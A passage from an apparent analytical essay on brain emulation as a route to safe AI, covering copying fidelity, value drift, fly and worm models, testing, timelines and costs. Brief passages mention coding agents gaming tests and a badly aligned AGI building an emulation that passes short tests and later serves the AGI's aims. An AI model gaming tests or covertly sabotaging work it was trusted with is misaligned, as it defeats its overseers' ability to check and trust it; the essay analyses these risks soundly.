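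This argument works for an unedited person who runs at close to human speed and has to answer to others. Such an emulation's situation would resemble that of a powerful official, and people have some experience choosing and restraining officials. The contrast with AI is too sharp, though, because AI models differ a good deal in their dispositions, as Vaid's experiments showed. A society would also need time to learn how to police emulations, and the first bad ones could do a lot of harm in the meantime.

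djbinder also compares emulations with living people. If the aim is to have someone with human values oversee AI, a living person with AI tools could do it for a small fraction of the cost, and the public would probably trust that person at least as much. An emulation would be worth the extra money mainly for work that needed great speed or many copies of one person, and it is in that kind of work that ordinary experience of people is least useful for predicting what it would do.

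## How accurate an emulation must be

Every real emulation will leave something out or get something wrong, but the argument from inherited values starts with a perfect copy. An emulation's safety depends on whether its errors change what the person wants, and on whether those changes grow as the emulation learns.

### What has to be copied

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation, which need only match outward behaviour, from emulation, which has to behave like the original for the same internal reasons. In its example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate that person very well, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The safety case needs emulation in this strict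 sense, since language models can already talk as a kind person would.

An emulation must first get the wiring right, because the wiring determines which neurons can influence which. Tracing software misses some connections. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that if the brain stores memories in its connections, missing some could erase or distort those memories.

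Modellers also need to know how strong each connection is. Electron microscope images let them count the synapses (contact points) between two neurons and measure their size, but both are only rough guides to strength. Some connections are electrical and don't appear in the wiring maps. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned the map of a female fruit fly into a working model of 172,433 neurons. A large neuron called the giant fibre normally triggers the fly's escape jump, but in the model its signal didn't reach the neuron that works the jump muscle until they added the missing electrical connection by hand.

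Neurons also differ in how they respond to the same input in the few milliseconds after it arrives. Hormones and chemicals such as dopamine alter those responses, which is partly why a hungry animal treats food differently from a full one.

A useful emulation needs rules for plasticity, the changes in connections between neurons that happen over hours and days. Without them, it cannot learn. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) uses a typical fly model without plasticity, in which each neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires if its inputs push it to −45. The effect of an incoming signal fades over about 5 milliseconds, and the neuron's voltage drifts back to rest over about 20. Loops of neurons can keep a signal going for longer by exciting one another, but once they stop, the model is exactly as it was before. An emulated person of this kind might manage a conversation but would then have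 no memory of it, like someone with severe amnesia.

The emulation's learning rules can be slightly wrong. Suppose a real brain keeps the average strength of some connection steady, while the copy strengthens it by 0.1% too much each day. The connection would be 0.7% too strong after a week and 44% too strong after a year. With uncorrected errors like this, the emulated person could drift a long way from the original. Real brains have processes that pull connections back towards a normal level, and a copy that included them might do much better. For example, if each day adds a fixed amount of strength and removes a fixed fraction, adding 5% too much never makes the connection more than 5% too strong.

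A sensible learning rule can also produce the wrong behaviour if another part of the model is inaccurate. Flies learn to avoid an odour when dopamine weakens certain connections in the mushroom body, a part of the brain. Minnick and colleagues added this rule to their model. At first, any odour activated 68% of the cells that should distinguish odours, compared with 5–10% in a real fly. Training the model to avoid one odour therefore weakened its response to a second by the same 18–19%, however little the two had in common.

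To fix this, they cut the output of one class of neuron to 15% of what the synapse counts implied. The response to the trained odour then fell by 31–36%, and the response to an unrelated odour fell by only 13–28% as much. An emulated person with a fault like the uncorrected one might learn to distrust everybody after being betrayed by one colleague.

### How large an error matters for safety

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap contains a strict definition of success. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t and X(t) the state of the model. The model starts within a small error of the brain and receives the same inputs. It counts as a simulation if its output matches and its state stays within a fixed bound,

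|x(t) − X(t)| < ε

and as an emulation if its state also changes by the same rules as the brain's.

Sandberg and Bostrom add that a brain probably cannot be simulated in this sense. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny differences growing until they dominate. An error of one part in a million that doubled every tenth of a second would reach the full size of the signal in two seconds. The original brain would not meet this standard either, since two runs from almost the same starting state would soon differ.

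They therefore suggest a looser standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation could then behave differently from the original, but only in ways the original might have behaved. This is closer to what safety requires, because such differences would not make the emulation more dangerous than the original.

But an error smaller than the noise can still matter more if it shifts every input in the same direction. If a neuron has 10,000 inputs of equal strength and each has an independent random error of 10%, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically off by about 0.1%. If each input is instead 1% too weak, the errors don't cancel and the total is off by 1%. Biases like this are quite likely in an emulation, because the same software would estimate all the strengths.

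A single accuracy figure for the whole brain can also hide a serious local fault. An emulation could be 99.9% accurate overall even if a circuit containing 0.1% of its neurons were completely wrong. Some patients with damage to the front of the brain have kept most of their intelligence but lost much of their social judgement. These cases give some support to Bostrom's caveat that copying values might require more accuracy than copying the ability to work.

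The roadmap's standard for a copy of a particular individual is no stricter on this point. It requires the emulation's activity to resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's. A copy of an unusually kind person could easily meet it even if the copy had lost half of that kindness.

A safety standard would have to limit errors in the emulation's choices rather than in its neurons. It might require that the emulation be hardly more likely than the original person to cause a catastrophe in any situation where one is possible. Nobody knows how accurately synapses must be modelled to meet that standard. At the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants guessed that emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside each cell. They were estimating the detail needed to make a brain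 work, and preserving a person's conscience may require more.

### What the worm and fly models can do

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, describes two attempts to simulate the worm. OpenWorm, begun in the 2010s, combined the wiring diagram with models of the worm's body and of the channels that carry current through a neuron's membrane. BAAIWorm, a later model by Chinese researchers, lets the simulated brain and body affect each other as the worm moves. Schons admires both projects, given their small budgets, but finds the simulated behaviour limited and often inaccurate. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) likewise treats BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not of the whole nervous system.

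Researchers have had a complete map of the worm's 302 neurons for forty years but have not produced a convincing emulation of it. Part of the reason is that signals in the living worm do not spread as the anatomy predicts, since some chemical messages bypass the synapses. Researchers have also recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues note that recordings alone are often consistent with many different sets of connection strengths, so modellers have to guess or fit much of what the map leaves out.

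The adult fruit fly has hundreds of times as many neurons, and its maps have improved quickly. In September 2026, Google and its partners published a complete map of a male's brain and central nervous system. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map to date. The best-known working model dates from 2024, when Philip Shiu and colleagues turned a map of a female's brain into a network of about 127,400 neurons, all following one simple equation. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses and used software to predict whether it excites or inhibits. The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions.

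Shiu later became head of engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that put this model into a simulated body. Andregg (2026) announced the result on 8 March 2026 in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, calling it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He did not explain how the figure was measured.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, is much more careful. In the demonstration, the fly found food by taste, stopped to clean off virtual dust, and ate. But the brain model did not move the legs directly. Real flies have more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and Eon used a handful of them to control speed, turning, grooming and feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turned these commands into movement. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affected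 the body. The model's visual system had little influence on the fly's behavior. Learning, hormones and states such as hunger were largely missing.

In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to the body in this way. Shiu partly agreed, telling the magazine that the fly was "not a full blown copy".

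Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington made the same point with an experiment, *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network that translated between the two. The simulated fly walked, though worms have no legs. One peer reviewer thought the warning was well justified but wanted the group to replace the worm's network with a random one, to see whether the worm's wiring contributed anything.

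Eon attributes the training to the leg controllers, although The Transmitter reports that the company also used reinforcement learning to join the pieces. On either account, a walking fly is poor evidence about Eon's brain model, because the skill of walking lies outside it. The brain model may still have contributed to the fly's behavior.

Minnick and colleagues compared their simulated fly with a version whose connections were shuffled, and trained neither. The intact fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources, and the shuffled one reached 18%. A month later, Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment and challenged this gap as evidence that the wiring matters. He traced the navigation to a rule that Minnick and colleagues had written by hand, which slowed the legs on the side with more odour. The network supplied only one number, which set how strongly the rule applied. Without the rule, the intact fly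 did no better than a random walk. With the rule in place and the number held fixed, the intact fly reached 23.5 sources and the shuffled one 22.9. The rebuilt intact fly found fewer sources than the original, but the rebuild reproduced the gap between real and shuffled wiring well enough to make the criticism convincing.

Muñoz Arias also ran wiring maps of a female and a male fly in simulated bodies to see what the wiring could do by itself. Both flies extended the proboscis in response to sugar and stiffened a leg when it was pushed. Neither could coordinate its six legs, and both tipped over. In free flight they lost their balance within a quarter of a second. Trained or hand-built controllers had to supply the missing coordination and balance, though the wiring could give them commands.

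| Model | Neurons | Copied | Fitted or added | How its makers judged it | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm and BAAIWorm | 302 in the animal | Wiring | Channel and body models, unmeasured strengths | Resemblance to a worm's movements | Most of the worm's behaviour |
| Shiu's fly brain | About 127,400 | Wiring, synapse counts | One equation for all neurons, predicted excitation or inhibition | Predictions about feeding and grooming, tested on real flies | Body, learning, hormones |
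| Eon's fly | About 140,000 by Eon's count | As in Shiu's model | Vision model, body, trained controllers, hand-set links | A video and an unexplained 91% | Learning, hormones, most links to the body |
| Minnick and colleagues' fly | 172,433 | Wiring of brain and nerve cord | Movement rules, a learning rule, one rescaled class of synapse | Known pathways, finding odours | Electrical connections, background activity |
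| Muñoz Arias's flies | 155,858 and 166,700 | Wiring of brain and nerve cord | Overall connection strength, artificial muscles, controllers | Comparison with shuffled networks | Learning, measured strengths, most electrical connections |

These advances show that simple model neurons can explain more than many people expected. But the fly models copy little beyond a wiring diagram. None has preserved what an individual fly had learned, which is the closest thing a fly has to a character.

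### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Mineault and colleagues think it impractical or impossible to record from every cell and synapse of the brain being copied. They expect machine learning to predict the missing properties from the scan. The safety case is that an emulation's values come from a person and not from training. Each property predicted by machine learning rather than measured in the scan weakens that claim a little.

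How much the use of trained models weakens the safety case for emulation depends on what the training rewards. Suppose researchers record the electrical behaviour of many human neurons, examine the same cells under a microscope, and train a model to predict a neuron's electrical behaviour from its microscope image. Its predictions for a new brain are estimates of human properties. They will tend towards the donors' average, so the emulation may lose some of the person's distinctive traits, but the traits that replace them will still be roughly human.

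Training the whole emulation until it behaves properly is much more dangerous. Many different settings can produce the right behaviour in training, and they may produce very different behaviour in other situations. The digital sphinx is an extreme case, in which training produced a fly's walk from the wrong animal's brain. If a human emulation came out of the scanner confused, and engineers trained it until it talked sensibly and did its job, its good behaviour would be evidence about the training, not about the person. It might also have learned to game the tests, like the coding agents that Vaid studied.

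One argument is that an artificial part is harmless if it does the same job as the part it replaces. Sandberg and Bostrom rely on scale separation. For example, a programmer can predict what a computer will do from its logical operations, without modelling the currents in its circuits. Brains may have a similar level, below which the details stop mattering. Linssen and Koene give the example of detailed neuron models, which divide a neuron into thousands of compartments. Modellers can often merge most of these with little change in how the neuron responds to its inputs. More detail doesn't always help, and a reviewer of *The digital sphinx* cites the Blue Brain Project, which set out to simulate a rodent's brain in great biological detail, as a warning against assuming that it does.

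Muñoz Arias's experiments give this reply some support. When different artificial muscles and motors replaced the fly's own, the leg reflex survived in 39 of 40 arrangements. Wiring details mattered more, and which ones mattered varied by function. The feeding response survived when neurons swapped partners with others of the same type, but almost disappeared when the number of synapses in each connection was shuffled. The leg reflex generally also depended on the exact partners.

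This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy a particular person. People have broadly the same types of neuron, so their memories and character presumably depend on which individual neurons connect strongly, and these shuffles destroy that kind of detail. A model that was right only about cell types might have human drives, perhaps including compassion, but nothing that the chosen person had learned. An abstract model is therefore more likely to be human in a general sense than to resemble the trustworthy person it was meant to copy.

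### How to check a copy

The most obvious test is to compare the emulation's behaviour with the original's. Linssen and Koene suggest a large battery of standard psychological tests, along with questions about personal memories and tests of professional skills. The emulation should match the original's results, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. They consider even a comprehensive battery "necessary, but not sufficient".

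They also expect a person's desires and goals to shift after losing a biological body, so they suggest testing immediately after the upload, before the shift confuses the comparison. That timing makes sense for checking the copying process, but the shift itself is one of the most important things to test for safety.

Researchers could also record neural activity from a living brain, withhold some of the recordings, and check how well the model predicts them. A public benchmark already does this for more than 70,000 neurons in young zebrafish. Such predictions work only over short periods, so Mineault and colleagues propose judging longer simulations by their "neural climate", meaning how often different patterns of activity occur. In people, however, single-neuron recordings cover almost none of the brain, so most of a human emulation could not be checked this way.

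Interventions are more revealing, because they test causes. If silencing a group of neurons changes an animal's behaviour, silencing the same group in the model should change it in the same way. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose role in real flies is known, and wrote down in advance what would count as success for each. Each pathway also had to fail when they shuffled the wiring, since a success that survived shuffling would be little evidence about the map. Seven of the 15 met both conditions. For a human emulation, researchers could simulate a dose of a drug the person had taken before and compare the two reactions. Silencing tests would be harder, because they need a baseline from the person's own brain and few volunteers would let anyone silence parts of it.

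Long-run tests are the only direct way to find slow drift, but present methods of scanning at this level of detail destroy the brain, so no original would remain to show how the person would have changed. Researchers could compare the emulation with other people as they age, but those people have not lived as software. Animals would allow a fairer test. For example, researchers could compare an emulated mouse with its living littermates over a whole lifetime. Even in animals, however, the longest neural recordings cover less than a hundredth of the lifespan.

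Good results on short tests are weak evidence about an emulation's values, because the failures that matter may be rare. If an emulation resisted 1,000 staged temptations in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, even if the staging was perfectly realistic. At that rate, 5,000 copies that each faced one such temptation a year would give in about 15 times a year.

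More tests would lower that figure, but only for the kinds of temptation that testers thought to stage, and only for the person as they were when tested. A learning error of 0.1% a day would be almost undetectable in a week of testing. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* asked how its makers could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they had not known from the start. Nobody has a good answer even for a fly, and a human emulation would be far more complicated to judge.

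Ordinary use would reveal some faults much sooner than others. An employer would notice on the first day if an emulated programmer could not write code, but an emulation that was slowly losing concern for other people might do its job satisfactorily for years. Companies that fix the faults they notice would therefore tend to produce emulations that match the original person more closely in skills than in values.

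## When emulation could arrive and how much warning it would give

Bostrom hopes that outsiders would see emulation coming. That hope is reasonable for scanning, which needs a lot of equipment, but less reasonable for the neuroscience that turns a scan into a working model. If computing is cheap when that neuroscience succeeds, a great many emulations could appear at once.

### How large a human scan would be

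The 2026 memo on emulation's costs and timing measures scanning in machine-years, the output of one microscope running continuously for a year. Twenty fast electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain, which comes to

20 × 4 = 80 machine-years

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. A human brain has about 1.2 million, or 2,400 times as much. At the same speed and resolution it would need

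80 × 2,400 = 192,000 machine-years

or about 190,000. A project with 19,000 microscopes would therefore take ten years. The memo's author puts the cost on the order of $100 billion. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain yet, so even the 80 is a projection. Schons cites an estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that allows five years for the mouse instead of four, which would raise the human figure to 240,000.

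Expansion microscopy may become much cheaper than electron microscopy. Technicians infuse the tissue with a gel that swells it to about twenty times its original width, making synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes. The best version so far images a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate a human brain would take about 900,000 machine-years, longer than with electron microscopy. Some light microscopes already record 56 times as fast, but not sharply enough for tracing neurons. If engineers could reach that speed without losing the sharpness, a brain would take about 16,000 machine-years and the microscopes might cost around $4 billion.

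A project to finish such a scan in a year would be hard to hide. It would need 16,000 microscopes, and manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable research instruments a year. Technicians would have to cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks and spend roughly two hours handling each one, which would take one or two thousand people. The raw images would fill about a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes. Schons estimates humanity's total data storage in 2025 at tens to hundreds of zettabytes.

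A slower project would attract less attention, since it could do the same work in ten years with 1,600 microscopes. The laboratory might also be smaller than the memo suggests. One appendix lists each swollen block as 16 centimetres across, but a one-millimetre block that swells to sixteen times its width is only 16 millimetres across. The 6,500 blocks in process at any time would then total about 27 litres of gel, rather than the 25 to 30 cubic metres given in the appendix.

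Progress in mapping is easy to measure. Schons reports that the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron and that recent fly maps cost about $100. To map a whole brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human.

But good measurements have not prevented surprises. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected a mouse map to take up to 17 years and cost $7–21 billion for human proofreading alone. Schons now thinks researchers could make one in about five years for $100 million. Expansion microscopy and protein labels that give each neuron its own colour account for part of the change. Google's tracing software, PATHFINDER, also cuts human checking about eightyfold. A government that relied on the 2023 figure would have overestimated the cost by a factor of at least 70 within about three years. Work that people do at screens can become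 cheap very suddenly, but labs still have to soak and scan the tissue.

### Forecasts for flies, mice and people

Schons gives dates and budgets for three stages, and calls those for mice and humans optimistic. They also depend on first succeeding with a smaller animal.

| First convincing emulation | Date | Cost | How far off it could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | In three to eight years | About $100 million | Not given |
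| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten times the cost, ten years later |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

The human estimate assumes that costs will keep falling. At present prices, Schons's extrapolation from the mouse puts the first human wiring map at about $100 billion, not counting the cost of modelling neurons. The error bars on the estimated date run from the late 2040s to about the end of the century.

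Researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains, so Schons expects the first models to be generic humans that don't preserve anyone's personality. He gives no date for one that does. This matters for safety because the argument from inherited values usually relies on copying someone trustworthy. The first human emulation he expects would be closer to Emma, the composite in Bradley and Saad's story.

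AI could bring these dates forward. Schons expects it to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of stages that have to happen in sequence. If a project spends half its time on analysis and half on chemistry and scanning, even instant analysis would only double its speed.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) gives some indirect evidence about timing. It surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about digital minds, meaning computers capable of subjective experience. The median participant gave brain simulations an 88% chance of being capable of such experience in principle, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems. But the median chance that a brain simulation would be the *first* digital mind was only 15%, compared with 50% for a machine-learning system. The participants' comments suggest that timing explains much of the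 difference. Some expected emulation only in the distant future or after AGI, and one pointed to the disappointments of Europe's Human Brain Project.

The 15% is not the chance that emulation will arrive before AGI, because if language models can never be conscious, an emulation could be the first digital mind decades after AGI. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously, which may have affected the figures.

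Emulation looks late by any of these estimates compared with forecasts for AGI. The prediction markets and computing-based models that Sarma and colleagues reviewed put AGI in the 2030s, and the newest forecasts are earlier still. Schons's date for emulating a human brain matches the 2047 median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but this compares an optimistic date for emulation with a middle estimate for AGI, and the survey is now three years old.

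### Which obstacle falls last

According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book, Bostrom noted that the order in which scanning, modelling and computing power become good enough affects how much warning people get.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, explored this by running a simple calculation 100,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. For each run he drew a level of detail that emulation might require, a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for the price of computing. He also drew a year within the next thirty for serious scanning research to begin, and then the number of years until scanning worked and until neuroscientists could interpret the scans. He let the time for neuroscience vary three times as widely as the time for scanning, because it is harder to predict. Emulation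 arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Half of the successful runs produced an emulation by 2064, and the middle half did so between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% produced an emulation before 2040.

| Last to arrive | Share of runs | Share with older price data | What it means for the arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | 32% | Long warning, few emulations at first |
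| Scanning | 8% | 17% | Perhaps many copies of very few people |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | Possibly sudden, perhaps with very many emulations |

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals and will be waiting for a computer powerful enough to emulate a human brain, so everyone will know roughly what is coming. If neuroscience is last, the scanners and computers will be ready, and the breakthrough could come after a long period of apparent failure, when most people have stopped watching the field.

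The order also affects how many emulations could run on the first day. Sandberg measured this as the number of emulations that $1 million of computing could run when emulation arrived, which he called the overshoot. When computing is the last obstacle, the overshoot is at most one, and sometimes only a thousandth. When something else is last, computers may have been getting cheaper for decades with no emulations to run on them. The overshoot was below 1,000 in the most typical runs but reached billions and more in the extreme ones. Sandberg was unsure how plausible the extreme results were.

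He also warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses. As the table shows, changing only the historical price data made neuroscience the most common last obstacle. The model helps show why the order matters, but it is poor evidence about which order to expect.

The present cost of computing is a better guide to which obstacle will be last. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 chips, which at $40,000 an hour would cost $350 million a year. That is within the range of budgets that Sandberg considered and small compared with what AI companies spend. If the estimate is even roughly right, somebody could already afford the computer, and the last obstacle will be scanning or neuroscience. Emulation can arrive suddenly if either of those comes last. Computing could still be the last obstacle if an emulation has to track the chemistry inside every cell.

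Neuroscience is also where a small team could make the most difference without attracting attention. Much of what is missing is the rules by which each type of neuron changes as it learns. To find these rules, researchers would grow neurons in dishes for one to three months, stimulate them, and then destroy them to see what had changed. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary, and nobody has worked out the full rules for even one type of neuron. But if a million were enough, a laboratory with about 60 microscopes could collect them in a year or so, which would be a far smaller operation than the scan.

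A similar surprise could come from methods that predict how a neuron behaves from its structure. On present trends, Schons does not expect anyone to record a whole mouse brain at high speed and single-cell resolution until late this century, if at all. Large emulations will therefore probably depend on predicting neurons' behavior from their structure. If a method worked reliably on one set of mammalian neurons, researchers could soon apply it to far more neurons without recording from each one.

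A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* gives a more general reason to expect a jump, which is that most technologies improve gradually because people design them gradually, but emulation would copy a finished design. The commenter compares developing emulation to trying to pick the lock on a nearby store of an advanced civilisation's nanotechnology. Better lockpicks would give people none of the nanotechnology until the lock opened, and then they would have all of it.

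Researchers will try worms, flies and mice first, and a simulated mouse that learned and behaved like a real one would be an unmistakable sign that human emulation was getting closer. The amount of warning would then depend on how long it takes to get from a mouse to a human. If no one has scanned a human brain by that point, somebody will have to build thousands of microscopes to do it, which probably guarantees at least a year of warning. If suitable human scans are already in storage and computing is plentiful, there may be almost no warning.

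### The first emulations' speed and price

In the essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson predicted that uploads could bring a "sharp transition" to a world they dominated. In a talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), he assumed that an emulation's cost would rise in proportion to its speed, up to perhaps ten million times human speed. At 16 million times, an emulation would live through a year in two seconds.

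The memo's much lower limit of about five times human speed comes from having to synchronise the chips after every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. To run at N times human speed, the chips must complete each 0.1-millisecond step in 100/N microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each handles about 4.3 million neurons and takes roughly 11 microseconds to update them.

| Speed relative to a human | Time for each step | Result with 20,000 chips |
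|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 microseconds | Ample time |
| 5× | 20 microseconds | About 9 microseconds left for exchanging signals |
| 10× | 10 microseconds | Too short for the neuron updates alone |
| 100× | 1 microsecond | About as long as one message takes to cross the network and return |

Adding chips would leave each one with fewer neurons to update, but by 100 times human speed the messages between chips would take up all the time available for each step. These limits apply to present-day hardware and to steps of 0.1 milliseconds. A model with steps ten times as long would have ten times as long to compute each one, and engineers might design special chips that communicate faster. Reaching Hanson's figure of millions would require something very different from a data centre full of today's processors.

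The first emulation might run slower than a person. The human-scale simulation at Fudan University took about ten hours to simulate five minutes, mostly because its chips were waiting for messages from one another. An emulation at that speed would need four months to live through one day. The slow speed would give people a lot of time to think about what they had made, but it would make the emulation very awkward to test.

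The price of emulation depends mainly on memory. The strengths and other properties of 170 trillion synapses take up 3 to 5 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing them would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips. The memo's central figure of 20,000 chips therefore relies on compressing the data further. Without that compression, an hour of emulation would cost $75,000 to $125,000.

Such prices would keep emulations rare if they arrived now, but the later emulation arrives, the less the cost of computing will slow its spread. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, then by 2048, around Schons's optimistic date, the memo's $40,000 an hour would have fallen to about $90, which is less than a senior professional costs. If the price halves every four years, it would be about $880. Both rates are guesses.

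### Eckersley and Sandberg on the order of research

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) examined whether brain emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and concluded that the danger probably depends on the order in which the research happens. Broadly, they think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If each emulation ties up an expensive computer, their number can grow only as fast as people build more computers, and governments can respond while there are still few emulations.

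The AI industry has since removed some of that advantage. On the forecast that the memo uses, the world's AI chips could have run about 900 emulations at the end of 2025 and will be able to run 5,000 at the end of 2027. A two-year delay therefore means that more than five times as many emulations could run on the first day. An earlier arrival is still better by this argument, but even if emulation arrived very early, there would now already be a lot of hardware to run it on.

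The value of a slower change also depends on what people would do with the time. *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, a post on Hanson's blog, notes that some people want to delay emulation to allow more time for serious thought about it, while others want visible efforts to start sooner because they doubt that serious thought will begin until then. The second group has a point, given how little attention emulation gets today. But their argument requires only that work start early, even if emulation arrives late, whereas Eckersley and Sandberg's argument about processors requires emulation to arrive early.

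Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. Scans of many different people could be ready to run by the time the modelling succeeds. If scanning comes last, the owners of the first scan could run vast numbers of copies of one person. As with the choice of whom to upload, variety makes the population safer only if no one person can cause a disaster alone.

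They call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario than the one about timing, with good reason. If many scans were already stored, neuroscience would be the last obstacle, so the world would get a greater variety of emulations but much less warning of their arrival. Scans would also cost several billion dollars each, so a project would be unlikely to collect hundreds of them before it knew how to use one, or even whether it had recorded the right information.

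Their third argument concerns computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their own processors, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. A thief could then run stolen emulations on other people's machines, or an emulation could spread by itself, and no government could be sure how many emulations a rival had.

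Eckersley and Sandberg think open research would make emulation safer if computers can be made secure, presumably because no single group would get far ahead in secret. But if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may be more dangerous, since anyone who could steal enough computing power could use the published methods. They point to some arguments that computers can be made secure, so they tentatively recommend open science and free software.

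That recommendation looks weaker in 2026. Christiano complained that unsophisticated attackers had got inside OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that even companies with a strong motive to protect their systems often fail. Emulation's need for many chips gives some protection for now, because a thief would have trouble using 20,000 of them unnoticed, but that protection will weaken as computing gets cheaper.

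### Emulation with AGI's help

If AGI arrives first, it could help build emulations. According to the memo, this would still take about a year or more, because AI can speed up the thinking much more than the laboratory work.

| Stage | Time with AGI's help | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how neurons behave and learn | 3–12 months | Growing each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months |
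| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | Scanning a brain, running the model, correcting mistakes |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing and imaging the tissue |

Most of the stages have to be done in sequence, so together they take 7 to 20 months. The author thinks six months is barely possible if simulations replace most of the experiments, everything works the first time, and about $10 billion of equipment speeds up the final scan. It seems more likely to take over a year.

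The author doubts that a superintelligence would find a quicker way to scan. At about 100 bits per synapse, the wiring of a human brain comes to some 2 petabytes, spread through 1.2 litres of tissue in details about 15 nanometres across. No known signal could carry that much information out of a living brain without damaging it. This is a good reason to doubt that people could be scanned painlessly while they sleep, but a weaker reason to doubt that dead tissue could be scanned faster. The author also admits to not having looked very hard for alternatives.

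Emulation that arrives a year after AGI may be too late to affect much. Unless something had stopped them, companies would have spent that year using AGI to build better AI, which would be far cheaper to run than an emulation.

The schedule also ends when the emulation starts running, before people would have much reason to trust it. Slow changes in character show up only over long periods of the emulation's own life. At five times human speed, observing ten years of that life takes two years. Running more copies would show how much they differ from one another but would not make any of them age faster.

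If people want emulations because they distrust the AGI, a further difficulty is that the AGI would decide how to model the neurons and fill in whatever the scan had missed. A badly aligned AGI could build an emulation that passed every short test and later behaved as the AGI intended. People could check some of the work against experiments on animals, but if they could check all of it, they would need much less of the AGI's help.

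### Emulation under a long moratorium

Governments might instead stop AI development before it reaches AGI and leave emulation to human researchers with today's tools. If Schons's dates are right, the moratorium would have to last at least twenty years, and perhaps seventy.

Suppose a moratorium has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, a figure invented for illustration. It would then have about a 32% chance (0.95²²) of lasting 22 years, until 2048, and about an 8% chance of lasting 50 years. A moratorium that began just after AGI, with AGI helping to develop emulation, might need to last only 20 months, and at the same rate it would have a 92% chance of doing so. But the pressure to break it would be much greater, because companies and governments would already have AGI and would know how valuable the next step could be. If that pressure raised the chance of collapse to 50% a year, the moratorium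 would have only a 31% chance of lasting 20 months, about the same as the earlier moratorium's chance of lasting 22 years.

A moratorium on AI could also bring emulation sooner. Fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, and the field's budget is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. According to the memo, spending on the scale of AI, in the hundreds of billions, would bring emulation meaningfully sooner. Some of the money and engineers freed by a moratorium might go to emulation. New laboratories take years to staff and equip, so the field could not use all of them at once, but that delay would matter much less over two decades.

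A moratorium on AI would probably restrict large collections of advanced chips, but an emulation needs tens of thousands of them, so the rules would have to allow for this. Inspectors would then have to make sure that a supposed emulation project was not secretly training AI. AI training relies on tensor cores, the parts of a chip that multiply large blocks of numbers, and brain simulation cannot use them. Governments could perhaps require emulation projects to use chips without tensor cores, which would be much less useful to anyone who wanted to train a large model.

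## Whether emulation research would speed up other kinds of AI

Research on brain emulation would also produce faster microscopes, better models of neurons and some understanding of how brains learn. Others could use these to build AI that is not an emulation. This could make emulation research dangerous even if emulated people were safe, and even if nobody ever finished an emulation.

### Why brain-inspired AI might come first

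Emulation and brain-inspired AI both depend on computing power and neuroscience, but brain-inspired AI may need less of each. Eth expects an emulation to take more computing power because it has to simulate many details of how the brain works. Emulation may also need more neuroscience, because its builders can't leave out an important mechanism they don't understand, while designers of brain-inspired AI can if they find another algorithm that does the same job.

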